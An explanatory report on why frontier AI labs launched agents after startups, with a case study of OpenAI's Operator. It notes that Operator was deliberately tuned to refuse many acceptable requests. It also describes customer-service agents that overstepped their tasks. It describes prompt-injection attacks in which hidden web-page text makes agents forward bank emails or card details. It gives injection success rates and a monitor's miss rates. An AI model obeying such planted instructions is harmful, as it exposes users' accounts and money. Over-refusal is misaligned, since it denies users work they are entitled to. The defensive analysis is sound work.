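# Why frontier AI labs launched some agents after startups: caution, immature models, other priorities or reaction

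## Which AI agents did frontier labs launch after startups?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a user's goal by taking a series of actions with software tools, under limited supervision. For example, a chatbot can recommend a restaurant for Friday evening, while an agent opens the booking site, picks a time and fills in the form. Frontier labs train the most capable general AI models. The main labs offering agents are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), and Meta and xAI also offer the newest kind of agent. Startups and a few lone programmers also offer agents, mostly built on models that someone else has trained.

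Between 2024 and 2026, the labs launched several kinds of agent after startups or independent programmers had. Observers have attributed this to fear of harm, unreliable models, other products taking priority, or a habit of moving only when a rival succeeded. Testing these explanations requires comparing launch dates, and the gap varied by type of agent. The labs were almost two years behind with web-browsing agents and about three months behind with AI browsers, but Google was arguably first with research agents.

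### What makes a system an agent

There is no generally accepted definition of an AI agent. In the launch video for Operator, OpenAI's web agent, chief executive Sam Altman loosely defined agents as systems that "can do work for you independently" (transcribed in Willison, 2025, *Introducing Operator*). *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 67 systems as they stood at the end of 2024, used more specific criteria. It looked for systems that let the user state a goal without spelling out the method, act on the world with little human mediation, behave as if pursuing an objective, and plan and carry out a series of steps. A system also had to show clearly more agency than ChatGPT running GPT-4o, which could already search the web and summarise the results.

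A year later, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) made the tests more concrete. An agent must do most of a task alone and turn to the user only for critical decisions. Given a high-level request, it must be able to make at least three tool calls, which are uses of outside software such as a search or a file edit. It must also have write access to a computer, so that it can change things, and be able to handle vague instructions and new tasks. The write-access requirement makes research agents a borderline case, because an agent that reads the web and writes a report changes very little besides the report.

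Most agents consist of a model and scaffolding, the ordinary software around it that supplies memory, planning aids and tools. In a browser agent, the scaffolding sends the model a screenshot of the page, the model returns an action such as a click or typing, and the scaffolding carries it out and takes a new screenshot. This loop repeats until the task is finished or the user has to step in. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), Operator works from screenshots in this way and hands control back to the user for logins and payment details.

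Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts*, a guide to the personal agents of 2026, lists three differences from chatbots that users can see. Personal agents can run on a schedule or when an event triggers them, instead of only responding to questions. They do tasks rather than describe how to do them, so they need access to email logins and sometimes credit card details. They also build a lasting profile of the user, whereas chatbots keep only a limited record of past conversations. A single product can be both a chatbot and an agent. ChatGPT launched in 2022 and added agent functions later, so a product's launch date is a poor guide to when its agent became available.

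Two terms come up whenever a lab launches an agent: research preview and system card. A research preview is a release to a limited group, labelled as unfinished. OpenAI released Operator this way to American subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan, and said the label meant that the product "has limitations and will evolve based on user feedback". A system card is a developer's published account of the risks it has tested for in a model or product and the safeguards it has added. Many cards cover a model but not the agent built around it; Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific cards for only four of the 30 products in their index.

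Prompt injection is the risk that recurs most often in the labs' launch documents for web agents. Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to find running shoes for under 100 dollars, and one of the product pages contains an instruction, hidden in white type on a white background, to open the user's email and forward the latest message from the bank. The model receives the user's request and the page's text in one stream, with nothing that reliably marks which words are the user's instructions, so it may follow the hidden one. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a user asks an agent to answer the night's emails and one of those emails causes it to send out bank statements. The same text would do little damage in a chatbot with no access to the mailbox. OpenAI notes that the danger grows with the sensitivity of the data an agent can reach and the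 length of the tasks it takes on.

### The launches, kind by kind

The table dates each product from when people outside the company could first use it, even if only a small group could. A video demonstration does not count.

| Kind of agent | First notable startup or independent product | First frontier lab product | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-use and browser agents | MultiOn, limited launch, January 2023 | Claude computer use, public beta for developers, 22 October 2024 | 21 months |
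| Autonomous coding agents | Devin, early access, 12 March 2024 | Jules, prototype, 11 December 2024; Claude Code, limited research preview, 24 February 2025 | 9 months to Jules, 11 to Claude Code |
| Research agents | GPT Researcher, open source, 13 July 2023 | Gemini Deep Research, paying subscribers, 11 December 2024 | 17 months behind an open-source project |
| General task agents | Manus, early 2025 | ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | About 4 months, though Operator preceded Manus |
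| AI browsers | Perplexity Comet, July 2025 | ChatGPT Atlas, October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Personal agents | Lindy, early 2024; OpenClaw, November 2025 | Grok Bot, public beta, August 2026; Muse, 8 September 2026; Dots, 29 September 2026 | About 2½ years from Lindy, 9 months from OpenClaw |

Agents that operate a web browser have the longest history. In September 2022, the startup Adept presented a model that clicked, typed and scrolled through a Chrome extension. Adept's *ACT-1* (2022), which the company called a capability preview, was a set of sped-up videos, with nothing for the public to try. MultiOn, founded by Omar Shaya and Div Garg, released a browser extension to a first group of users in January 2023. That date comes from Krishnan (2024), in *Amazon Alexa Fund portfolio company MultiOn aims to be a personal assistant*, and deserves a little caution because the article is an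 investor's account of its own investment.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI introduced their agents within about three months of each other. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced a feature that let developers have Claude look at a screen, move a cursor and type. It covered the whole computer, whereas MultiOn's extension worked in a browser, but it was a tool for developers rather than a consumer app. Seven weeks later, on 11 December, Google announced Project Mariner, an agent that worked in the user's own Chrome browser (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Hassabis (2024) described it in *Introducing Gemini 2.0* as an early research prototype, open to "trusted testers". OpenAI's Operator followed on 23 January 2025 and was the first of the three that ordinary customers could pay for and use, though only in the United States.

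Startups had a shorter lead in coding agents. Cognition introduced Devin in March 2024. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) described a system with its own command line, code editor and browser that could take on an engineering task and report back. That December, Google announced Jules, an experimental agent that works on issues in the code-hosting service GitHub, alongside Mariner. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* presented Claude Code as the company's first agentic coding tool, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on 24 February that it was available to a limited number of users, first come, first served. OpenAI launched its cloud coding agent, Codex, in May 2025.

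Research agents, which search the web at length and return a written report, are the clearest exception to the pattern. Citron (2024), in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, announced Google's version for paying subscribers on 11 December 2024, and OpenAI released one under the same name, deep research, in February 2025. Google says it pioneered the product category, which seems fair for mass-market products, but the idea is older. Product Hunt's *GPT Researcher* (2023) records the launch of an open-source agent for the same job in July 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-Researcher is an AI agent for autonomous research* describes how that program came up with research questions, gathered material from more than 20 web sources and wrote up the result. The 17-month lag in the table is therefore behind free software, not a company with customers.

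It is harder to say whether a lab or a startup launched the first general task agent, because that depends on how much more than web browsing "general" has to cover. Manus takes a broad request and works through it with a browser and other tools. Staufer and colleagues put it in the same class as ChatGPT agent, into which OpenAI folded Operator on 17 July 2025. By that comparison OpenAI came second, since Manus had opened its preview in March. But Operator had been on sale since January, and it already did much of what people wanted from a general agent, including ordering groceries, filling in forms and booking a campsite. If unpolished open-source software counts, AutoGPT came before all of these. This free program was already an inspiration for GPT Researcher in mid-2023.

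The lag for AI browsers also depends on how the category is defined. Perplexity, a search startup, released its Comet browser in July 2025. Anthropic began a small trial of Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, in August, and OpenAI released the ChatGPT Atlas browser in October. Three months is hardly a lag in product development. But if the category is defined by having an agent inside the user's own browser, rather than a new browser built around an agent, MultiOn and Mariner belong in this row too, and the gap becomes 23 months.

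Personal agents have access to a user's mail, calendar and accounts, and keep working after the user closes the app. Hindustan Times dates Lindy to early 2024 and OpenClaw to November 2025. Among the labs, it dates the public beta of Grok Bot to August 2026 and the launch of Meta's Muse to 8 September. OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September, Shivam reported that week in *Chatbots to always-on AI*. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 applications. By then Google also had Gemini Spark, a round-the-clock agent for Gmail, Docs and Sheets. If its first users came before August, the lag between startups and labs is a little shorter than the table shows. Instinct, a rival to Muse that recently raised 350 million dollars, is part of the same wave of agents.

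The last row gives a range of 9 months to 2½ years because sources disagree about whether Lindy was an agent in 2024. The newspaper counts it as a personal agent, but Casper and colleagues left it out of their index because they considered it a framework for developing agents. OpenClaw is the safer starting point, since nobody disputes its classification.

### Demonstrations, waitlists and general release

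Startups and labs often announce products long before most people can use them, so the length of almost any lag depends on which event is counted. Cognition announced Devin on 12 March 2024 with a waitlist, and made it generally available on 10 December at 500 dollars a month for engineering teams (*Devin is now generally available*, 2024). Google announced Jules, still a prototype, the next day. That was nine months after Devin's announcement but only one day after any team could buy it. Anthropic's lag with Claude Code is 11 months by the first measure and 11 weeks by the second.

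The range is wider for browser agents. Claude computer use, the labs' first such agent that outsiders could use, came 25 months after Adept's videos and 21 months after MultiOn's limited launch. But MultiOn had more than 30,000 people on its waitlist in November 2023 and planned to release its finished product, a mobile app, in early 2024. Counting from that planned release, the gap is less than a year. If a developer feature and a $200 research preview don't count as consumer launches, the labs' first consumer launch was ChatGPT agent in July 2025, 30 months after MultiOn's limited launch.

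The first and second AI Agent Index used different rules for which systems to include. The first was meant to list deployed systems but included some that leading companies had announced and not yet deployed, such as Project Mariner. The second excluded "limited pre-releases". Under that rule, Mariner would not have counted in December 2024, and Claude Code probably would not have counted in its first weeks. Launch dates are easier to compare when both are for limited releases or both are for general sale. The table compares limited releases where possible, which tends to lengthen the startups' lead because small companies give rough versions to a few users very early.

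Casper and colleagues traced the earliest deployments in their index to early 2023, but found that about half of the systems came out in the second half of 2024, when Anthropic and Google introduced their first agents. The labs therefore launched after the first startup in each category, but at about the same time as the typical agent developer.

### Startups built on the labs' own models

A startup that launches an agent before the frontier labs usually depends on those labs' models. VentureBeat reported that Cognition had used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to power Devin since its inception. According to Cognition's *A review of OpenAI’s o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* (2024), OpenAI offered the startup early access to o1, a series of reasoning models, and Cognition spent several weeks replacing GPT-4o with it in parts of a simplified Devin. The AI Agent Index's *Devin* entry lists the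 underlying models as variable, including o1. GPT Researcher ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents in the 2025 index relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and that only the frontier labs and Chinese developers ran their own models.

When Devin appeared, OpenAI was already selling the underlying model to Cognition and anyone else who wanted to use it, but did not yet have a finished coding agent under its own name. In most rows of the table, the lag in the last column is the wait for the lab's finished product, so it is a poor guide to when the lab first had a model capable of the work.

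Startups did not depend entirely on the labs' models. Adept trained ACT-1 itself, so it had the underlying ability early, though it showed it only on video. The production version of Devin used models that Cognition had trained further on its own data, along with software around them for planning and checking. A lab that wanted a comparable agent would have had to do similar engineering itself.

A lab could supply a startup with models and, within a few months, also compete with it. When Anthropic opened computer use to developers in October 2024, it named Cognition, Replit and The Browser Company among the firms already trying it, and Replit was using it to build a feature of its own coding agent. Four months later, Anthropic introduced Claude Code in an announcement that also quoted Cognition praising the new Claude model's ability to plan code changes.

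## What would caution, immature models, other priorities and reaction each predict?

OpenAI sold GPT-4 to Cognition for more than a year before it had its own coding agent. Each of the four explanations for that wait is easy to believe in hindsight, so it helps to decide in advance what evidence would disprove it.

Caution means the lab could have launched earlier but chose not to because it feared harm. With the same model, staff and rivals but less danger, it would have launched sooner. Immaturity means the model failed too often at ordinary tasks for the product to be worth offering, so a better model would have brought the launch forward. The priorities explanation is that the lab had committed its engineers and computing power to other products, so more of either would have brought the launch forward. Reaction means the lab launched because a rival's agent had succeeded, and would have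 launched later or not at all without that rival.

Caution, immature models and other priorities all explain why a lab did not launch an agent earlier, while reaction explains why it launched when it did but not what delayed it.

### The predictions

| Explanation | Before launch | At launch | Afterwards | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | A working agent stays in testing while the lab forgoes sales | Added safeguards; access for few users or only for low-risk tasks | Access widens as safeguards do better in tests | The lab ships with the same known weaknesses it had months earlier |
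| Immature models | The agent often fails at ordinary tasks, and so do startups' agents built on the same model | Launch comes soon after a rise in measured reliability, often with a new model | Limits loosen with each better model | Reliability was just as high long before launch |
| Other priorities | Staff and computing power visibly go to other products | Launch follows a reorganisation, a round of hiring or the completion of another product | Updates and capacity depend on the agent's new rank in the company | A full team worked on the agent throughout |
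| Reaction | Little sign of a launch until a rival's agent wins users or money | Launch follows that success, with signs of haste such as missing features or safety documents | Safeguards and repairs arrive after release | The lab had fixed the date before the rival succeeded |

Some of these observations fit more than one explanation. A lab might limit access out of caution or because it is short of computing power. In April 2026 Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that demand had stretched its infrastructure and that "compute is a constraint across the entire industry". The two explanations differ in when access should widen, since a cautious lab would open the product to more people after improving its safeguards, and a lab short of computing power would do so after getting more chips.

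A shortage of computing power is also a weaker explanation for the lag than it first appears, because a startup's agent that runs on a lab's model uses the lab's computing power. The lab was therefore already using some of that power for agents. This objection doesn't apply to a shortage of engineers, since startups build their agents with their own.

Launches that come close together are also ambiguous, because the labs may have released their browser agents in quick succession either in response to each other or because their models became good enough at about the same time. Economic theory gives some reason to expect haste. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a 2026 working paper in which Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn model firms racing to develop advanced AI. But a general model of competition can't show that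 a lab hurried a particular product. The time needed to build the product is more useful evidence. A lab that launches two weeks after a rival almost certainly began work before the rival's launch, though it may have moved its own launch date in response.

The immaturity prediction is also approximate, because developers can anticipate improvements. *Benjamin Mann on Anthropic and AGI* reports the working rule of the Anthropic team that produced Claude Code, "build for the model 6 months from now". Mann, a co-founder, expected things that worked 20% of the time to work reliably half a year later. A team that follows this rule may release a rough preview shortly before reliability rises. A launch a year after the rise would still count against the immaturity explanation.

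### Statements and costly acts

Labs explain their own timing in launch posts and interviews, and safety is about the most flattering motive they could give. Claims that people can make without giving anything up tend to lose their value as evidence. MIT IDE's *Can costly signals fix hiring* describes an online labour market where workers could mark themselves as available for 30 or more hours a week. At first the label helped employers find willing workers. Eventually 88.6% of workers had chosen it, however busy they were, and they accepted invitations barely more often than workers who claimed limited availability.

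Political scientists and economists therefore look for costly signals. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines these as statements or actions "for which the sender will pay a price" if it fails to follow through. The price can be political, reputational or monetary. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms:

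- Tying hands: a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, that would embarrass the company if it broke its word.
- Sunk costs: spending built in from the start, for instance on testing facilities.
- Installment costs: a price that the company pays in the future instead of the present.
- Reducible costs: money paid up front that the company can partly recover, as with research into more interpretable models.

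Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that Anthropic had narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose catastrophic risk. Under the revised policy, the promise to delay lapses if the company no longer believes it has "a significant lead". That policy concerns far larger dangers than an agent making a mistaken purchase, but it shows why a pledge is weaker evidence of caution when the company can rewrite it once keeping it becomes burdensome.

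Showing that a delay hurts the lab is not enough either. *Does AI Cheapen Talk*, citing the economist Michael Spence's 1973 work, explains that signals are informative because they are harder for some senders to produce than for others. A delay is good evidence of caution only if a company without safety concerns would have found it harder to accept. A lab whose agent doesn't yet work gives up nothing by announcing that it will wait.

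Safety talk can even bring in money. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, one of them says that customers often choose Claude because they "know it's safer". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Fudan University (2026) notes that outside observers connected Anthropic's June 2026 call for a slowdown with its confidential filing for a share listing a few days earlier. None of this proves the concern insincere, but even a company that wasn't concerned about safety would have reason to say it was.

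### A worked example

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the odds before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

Suppose an observer thinks a late launch is equally likely to come from a cautious firm or a reactive one, so the odds are 1 to 1. All the probabilities in this table are invented.

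| Evidence | Probability from a cautious firm | Probability from a reactive firm | Likelihood ratio | Chance the firm was cautious, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety statement at launch | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 53% |
| No safety statement | 5% | 15% | 0.33 | 25% |
| Finished product held back for months | 30% | 5% | 6 | 86% |
| No product held back | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 42% |

The safety statement barely changes the estimate, because nearly every firm makes one. Not making one would change it more. Although most cautious firms in this example never hold back a finished product, doing so changes the estimate a lot because reactive firms do it so rarely.

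If a firm both makes the statement and holds back the product, the ratios multiply to about 6.7, which gives an 87% chance of caution. Multiplying them assumes that, among firms of the same type, those that make the statement are no more likely to hold back the product. Repeated statements break that assumption. Multiplying the ratios for ten safety statements would triple the odds of caution, even though one communications team may have written all ten.

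The strong result also depends on the 5% in the third row. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, points out that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the company called its Mythos model too dangerous to release, and that the model went on sale two months later with added guardrails. If withholding a product attracts investors, more of the reactive firms will do it. Raising the 5% to 15% cuts the ratio from 6 to 2 and the chance of caution from 86% to 67%. So one has to check what a company gained from a delay before treating the delay as costly.

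### Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022

The best-known case of a lab holding back a launch involves a chatbot rather than an agent. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic, then a startup of about 50 people, had just finished training the first Claude. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that chief executive Dario Amodei knew releasing it could bring fame and fortune, but worried about the consequences and chose to continue internal safety testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

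In the CSET paper, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner interpreted the delay as a costly signal. They classed the lost revenue as an installment cost and argued that bearing it made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible. In a sentence quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, they wrote that Anthropic had shown its willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to spur. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so loyalty to an employer can't explain her praise for a competitor. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reported that Altman met with Toner about the paper, which seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety protocols and praise Anthropic's.

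Perrigo writes that the decision likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. In a 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV, Amodei called it "very commercially expensive" and said that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. But these losses are evidence of Anthropic's motive only to the extent that the company expected them. Hardly anyone in mid-2022 expected a chatbot to become one of the fastest-growing products in history, so Anthropic probably expected to lose much less.

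The evidence for Anthropic's motive also comes mostly from its own leaders. A 50-person company might have had other reasons to wait, such as too few staff and servers for a mass-market product. The delay also benefited Anthropic. Perrigo reports that many people in the AI-safety community found Amodei more credible than other executives because of it, and quotes co-founder Jack Clark describing the company's essential bet as showing "that a safer technology makes more money".

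Critics add that the restraint did not last. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the charge that Anthropic's leaders had given early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model then available to the public. That release is weak evidence about the motive in 2022, but it is a good reason not to treat one costly act of restraint as proof of lasting caution.

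Even on Amodei's account, caution explains only part of the timing, since a rival's launch ended the delay. The company waited because it feared starting an arms race, and once ChatGPT had started one, Amodei told the podcast, "now we can release our model". He thinks the world "probably" gained a few months.

That makes the precedent hard to apply to agents. A lab afraid of starting a race has no reason to wait once someone else has started it, but a rival's launch doesn't make the lab's own agent any less likely to leak a customer's bank statements. The 2022 decision is fairly good evidence that Anthropic was then willing to forgo a launch to avoid a race, but much weaker evidence that any lab later delayed an agent to protect its users.

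### Where caution and immaturity overlap

Prompt injection is a reliability defect as well as a safety risk, because a model that follows an attacker's instructions has failed to do what its user asked. If OpenAI delayed Operator over prompt injection, the delay could reflect both caution and an immature model.

Agents can cause harm even without an attacker. *AI 139 The Overreach Machines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an analysis of agents doing simulated customer-service work, some of which booked flights from the wrong airport or refunded customers more than necessary. A lab that held back such an agent would be avoiding both harm to its customers and the embarrassment of a bad product. Companies also treat safety and product quality as one concern. In *Building Anthropic*, a founder gives both hallucination (invented facts) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its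 rules) as examples of customers' concern about safety.

Two separate measurements can often distinguish caution from immaturity: the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes and the share of injection attacks that succeed against it. If a lab launches after task completion improves, while the attack success rate remains high, immaturity better explains the timing. Caution is the better explanation if the agent could complete most tasks months before launch and work during those months reduced the attack success rate.

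The two rates don't necessarily improve together. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows similar regressions. A lab therefore can't count on the next model to solve the problem, and a launch that coincides with a better model doesn't prove that the agent had become safer.

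Some safeguards don't help distinguish caution from immature models. Asking the user to confirm a purchase stops orders that an attacker tricked the agent into placing, but it also catches the agent's own mistakes, such as booking a flight to the wrong airport. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages is better evidence of caution, because it does little for an agent that clicks the wrong button.

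### Several causes for one launch

The explanations can also be true together. Suppose a lab's model becomes reliable enough for a browser agent in June, and the lab plans six months of work on safeguards before a December launch. In September a startup's agent becomes popular, and the lab moves its launch up to October. Immaturity explains why the lab launched nothing before June, caution explains the wait from June to October, and reaction explains why the launch came two months ahead of plan. An observer would attribute the launch entirely to reaction if they saw only the two launch dates, or to caution if they read only the system card. For a real launch, it is more useful to ask how many months of the delay each cause accounts for, which usually requires evidence of when the lab had a working product.

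## Did fear of prompt injection hold back OpenAI's Operator when Anthropic shipped first?

The evidence that caution delayed a launch is unusually direct for Operator, OpenAI's web agent. Anthropic opened computer use to developers on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI released Operator 93 days later, on 23 January 2025. About two weeks before Operator's release, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI was taking so long because of prompt injection. But Anthropic knew about the same attacks and launched anyway, so worry about them can't by itself explain both dates.

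### Two products with the same weakness

Claude computer use was a component for programmers. Willison (2024) explained on launch day, in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*, that Anthropic did not provide a computer for the model to control, so developers had to set up their own. Operator was a finished product. Customers typed a request on a website, and the agent worked in a copy of Chrome on OpenAI's servers.

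An attacker who took control of Claude while it ran on a developer's everyday work computer could reach the files and saved passwords there. An attacker who took control of Operator was confined to OpenAI's browser, but could still use any site the customer had logged into through it.

Anthropic and OpenAI listed similar precautions. The main difference was that Anthropic's *Computer use (beta)* documentation recommended most of them to developers, while OpenAI built them into the product, as its *Operator System Card* (2025) describes.

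| Safeguard | Claude computer use | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Anthropic told developers to use a separate virtual machine or container | OpenAI ran the browser on its own servers |
| Passwords and card details | Anthropic told developers to keep them away from the model | The user took control to type them, and OpenAI took no screenshots meanwhile |
| Approval of important actions | Anthropic told developers to have a human confirm them | OpenAI trained the model to ask |
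| Limits on websites | Anthropic told developers to allow only chosen sites | OpenAI blocked some sites and made the user supervise on others |
| Resistance to injection | Anthropic trained the model | OpenAI trained the model and had a second model watch the screen |

### What OpenAI's staff said

Stephanie Palazzolo's *Why OpenAI is Taking So Long to Launch Agents*, published by The Information on 7 January 2025, opens with a malicious website that tells a shopping agent to steal the user's credit card information. Other outlets relayed the findings. Landymore wrote in *There’s a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered “Agents”* that OpenAI was still grappling with such attacks. An OpenAI employee had told The Information that the danger was much greater with an agent that controls a computer than with a chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly launching ChatGPT's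 first browser agent "Operator" this week* (2024) added in an update that safety concerns about prompt injection had "apparently" delayed the launch.

Landymore also relayed that Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude surprised some OpenAI employees. Anthropic had acknowledged the danger but, in their view, had done little more than advise developers to isolate Claude from sensitive data.

These employees were well placed to know why Operator hadn't launched, but their account deserves some skepticism. They were unnamed, and caution was the most comfortable explanation for why OpenAI was trailing a smaller rival in a field it had entered early. Neither Landymore nor The Decoder gives an earlier launch date that OpenAI had missed.

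A few weeks earlier, on 14 December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wrote on X that Anthropic had released a computer-using agent "without any safety mitigations". He added, "I can only imagine the negative reactions if OpenAI made a similar release". TechRadar's *OpenAI Operator leak suggests it's coming to the ChatGPT Mac app soon* (2025) reproduces the post.

In the post, Zaremba complained that the public's view of AI companies' safety differed from reality, and he also criticised Elon Musk's company, xAI. The quoted passage doesn't explain Operator's timing, but it suggests that OpenAI expected more blame than Anthropic for the same release. That would give OpenAI a reason to wait longer even if both companies cared equally about the people who might lose money, and the delay could easily be mistaken for greater concern for users.

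Zaremba was also wrong that Anthropic had no mitigations. Anthropic reported in *Developing a computer use model* that it had kept Claude off the internet during computer-use training and had built classifiers, programs that flag suspicious requests. It also had systems to steer Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and dealing with government websites. One early user, Nearcyan, spent eight hours with the new model and got it to order lunch. Nearcyan said, in comments quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5*, that Anthropic had trained Claude so firmly against logins and purchases that the previous model did the job better.

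Zaremba had a stronger case on prompt injection. Willison (2024) quotes Anthropic's statement that it had built test sets of injection attacks and trained the new model on adversarial examples. But the same passage defines prompt injection as an attack by a malicious user who tries to override a developer's instructions to the model. With a web agent, the attack usually comes from a web page rather than the user. Training against malicious users may help there too, but Anthropic warned developers that Claude would sometimes obey commands in web pages or images even when they conflicted with the user's request.

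### Was Operator later than planned?

According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Nears Launch of AI Agent Tool to Automate Tasks for Users* (2024), OpenAI's leaders told a staff meeting on 13 November that they would release Operator in January, both as a research preview and through the API, which lets developers build on a model. That also came from an anonymous source, but the research preview did appear in January, on the 23rd.

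So fear of prompt injection did not delay Operator past the date set in November. It is harder to tell whether it had delayed the launch before then, because Bloomberg's report came three weeks after Anthropic's launch and contains no earlier plan. OpenAI might have postponed an autumn launch until January to work on safeguards. It might equally have chosen January because the agent would be ready by then, or rushed to launch in January in response to Anthropic's release. The only clue is that Bloomberg's source described the browser tool as the agent project "nearest completion", which suggests that OpenAI did not yet have a finished product to hold back, though the unfinished part could have been the safeguards.

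The other half of the plan, developer access through the API, slipped. On launch day OpenAI promised it only "soon". In the system card, OpenAI wrote that the API "introduces new attack vectors by enabling control over entire computers, not just browsers", and committed to releasing it safely and in stages. All-In Predictions (2025), a website that checks forecasts made on a podcast, dates the arrival of a computer-use tool in OpenAI's API to 11 March 2025, nearly six weeks after the end of January.

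This smaller delay is better evidence of caution than the wait for Operator itself. OpenAI missed a reported date, and the security reason it gave applied to the part it postponed but not to the part it released on time. An ordinary engineering problem could have caused the same delay, and OpenAI would naturally give the safety reason in a system card and omit any others. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from a company worried about how much of a computer an attacker could reach.

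Anthropic's October release was also an API feature, so OpenAI's API release is a fairer comparison than Operator. It came 20 weeks after Anthropic's, while Operator came 13 weeks after. OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic in finished products for ordinary customers.

### How OpenAI reduced the risk before launch

OpenAI began its safety work on Operator by having staff from its safety, security and product teams try to make an unprotected version misbehave, with instructions to step in before it did real harm. OpenAI then added some safeguards and gave access to outside testers in 20 countries, who looked for ways around them. Because the agent was connected to the live internet, some testers built mock websites and emails to demonstrate their attacks safely. OpenAI concedes that testing this cautiously may have hidden the worst cases.

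OpenAI next measured how well the model resisted injections by itself. It collected 31 scenarios that had fooled some earlier version of the model and whose outcome a program could check.

| Version of the model | Susceptibility | Roughly how many of the 31 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigations | 62% | 19 |
| Prompting only | 47% | 15 |
| Final model | 23% | 7 |

Prompting, meaning written instructions to the model, cut the rate by 15 percentage points, and other changes to the model cut it by another 24. Staff then reviewed the scenarios by hand and judged that only one "truly concerning" failure remained.

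A separate model, the prompt injection monitor, inspected the screen while Operator worked and paused the task if it detected a suspected attack. OpenAI tested it on 77 injection attempts from its red-teaming sessions, in which testers play the attacker. The monitor caught all but one of the attempts (99% recall), and 90% of its alarms were correct (90% precision). The missed attempt was a borderline case that had not worked on Operator. The monitor also caught the one concerning scenario left over from the set of 31.

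The remaining safeguards limited what Operator could do after an attack succeeded. On sensitive sites such as email services, watch mode paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. Operator was also supposed to ask before sending an email or completing a purchase. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked 92% of the time it should have. It refused banking transactions and other high-stakes tasks 94% of the time. OpenAI designed these measures mainly to guard against the agent's own mistakes, but they also work as what it calls "speed bumps" for attackers, and they don't depend on anyone recognising the attack.

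OpenAI also made Operator refuse too much. On its standard test for needless refusals, GPT-4o passed 90% of the time and Operator only 55%. OpenAI wrote that it had tuned refusals to be "especially cautious" for the initial release. Refusing so many acceptable requests makes an agent less useful, so this is stronger evidence of caution than any statement in a launch post. But it isn't evidence about prompt injection, because those refusals guard against users who ask for something harmful and do little for a well-meaning user who opens a malicious web page.

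### What launching at 23% implies

The 23% figure may overstate or understate the share of malicious websites that could rob an Operator customer. OpenAI chose the scenarios because earlier versions had failed them, so they were harder than a random sample, and it notes that not every one was an actual concern. But OpenAI knew about all 31 and could work on them, whereas a real attacker can write a new one and keep trying until it works.

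The monitor's 99% recall needs similar care. After one red-teaming session turned up new attacks, OpenAI updated the monitor and raised its recall from 79% to 99% in a day. Before the update, the monitor was missing about a fifth of the attempts, so 79% may be the better guide to how well it catches attacks that nobody at OpenAI has seen yet.

The monitor's recall makes a large difference to how many attacks get past both defences. Suppose that 23% of attacks succeed against the model, and that the monitor is equally likely to miss an attack whether or not it succeeds. About 2 attacks in 1,000 would then get past both defences at 99% recall, compared with about 48 at 79%. The true number could be higher, since wording that works against one model may well work against another. It could also be lower, because confirmations and watch mode would stop some of the remaining attacks.

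A stricter monitor would have caught more attacks but interrupted users more often. In normal use, Operator's monitor flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. Attacks are rarer than that. If one screen in 10,000 contained a real attack (an invented figure), the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for each attack it caught, and only 3% of its alarms would be correct. The 90% precision in OpenAI's test depends on a test set full of attacks. Willison shared an example from the policy researcher Miles Brundage, in which Operator stopped work on a meme because the user's own caption, "I can assist with any user request", looked like an injected instruction. The user had to click a button to mark it safe. People who see many such warnings are likely to start clicking without reading them.

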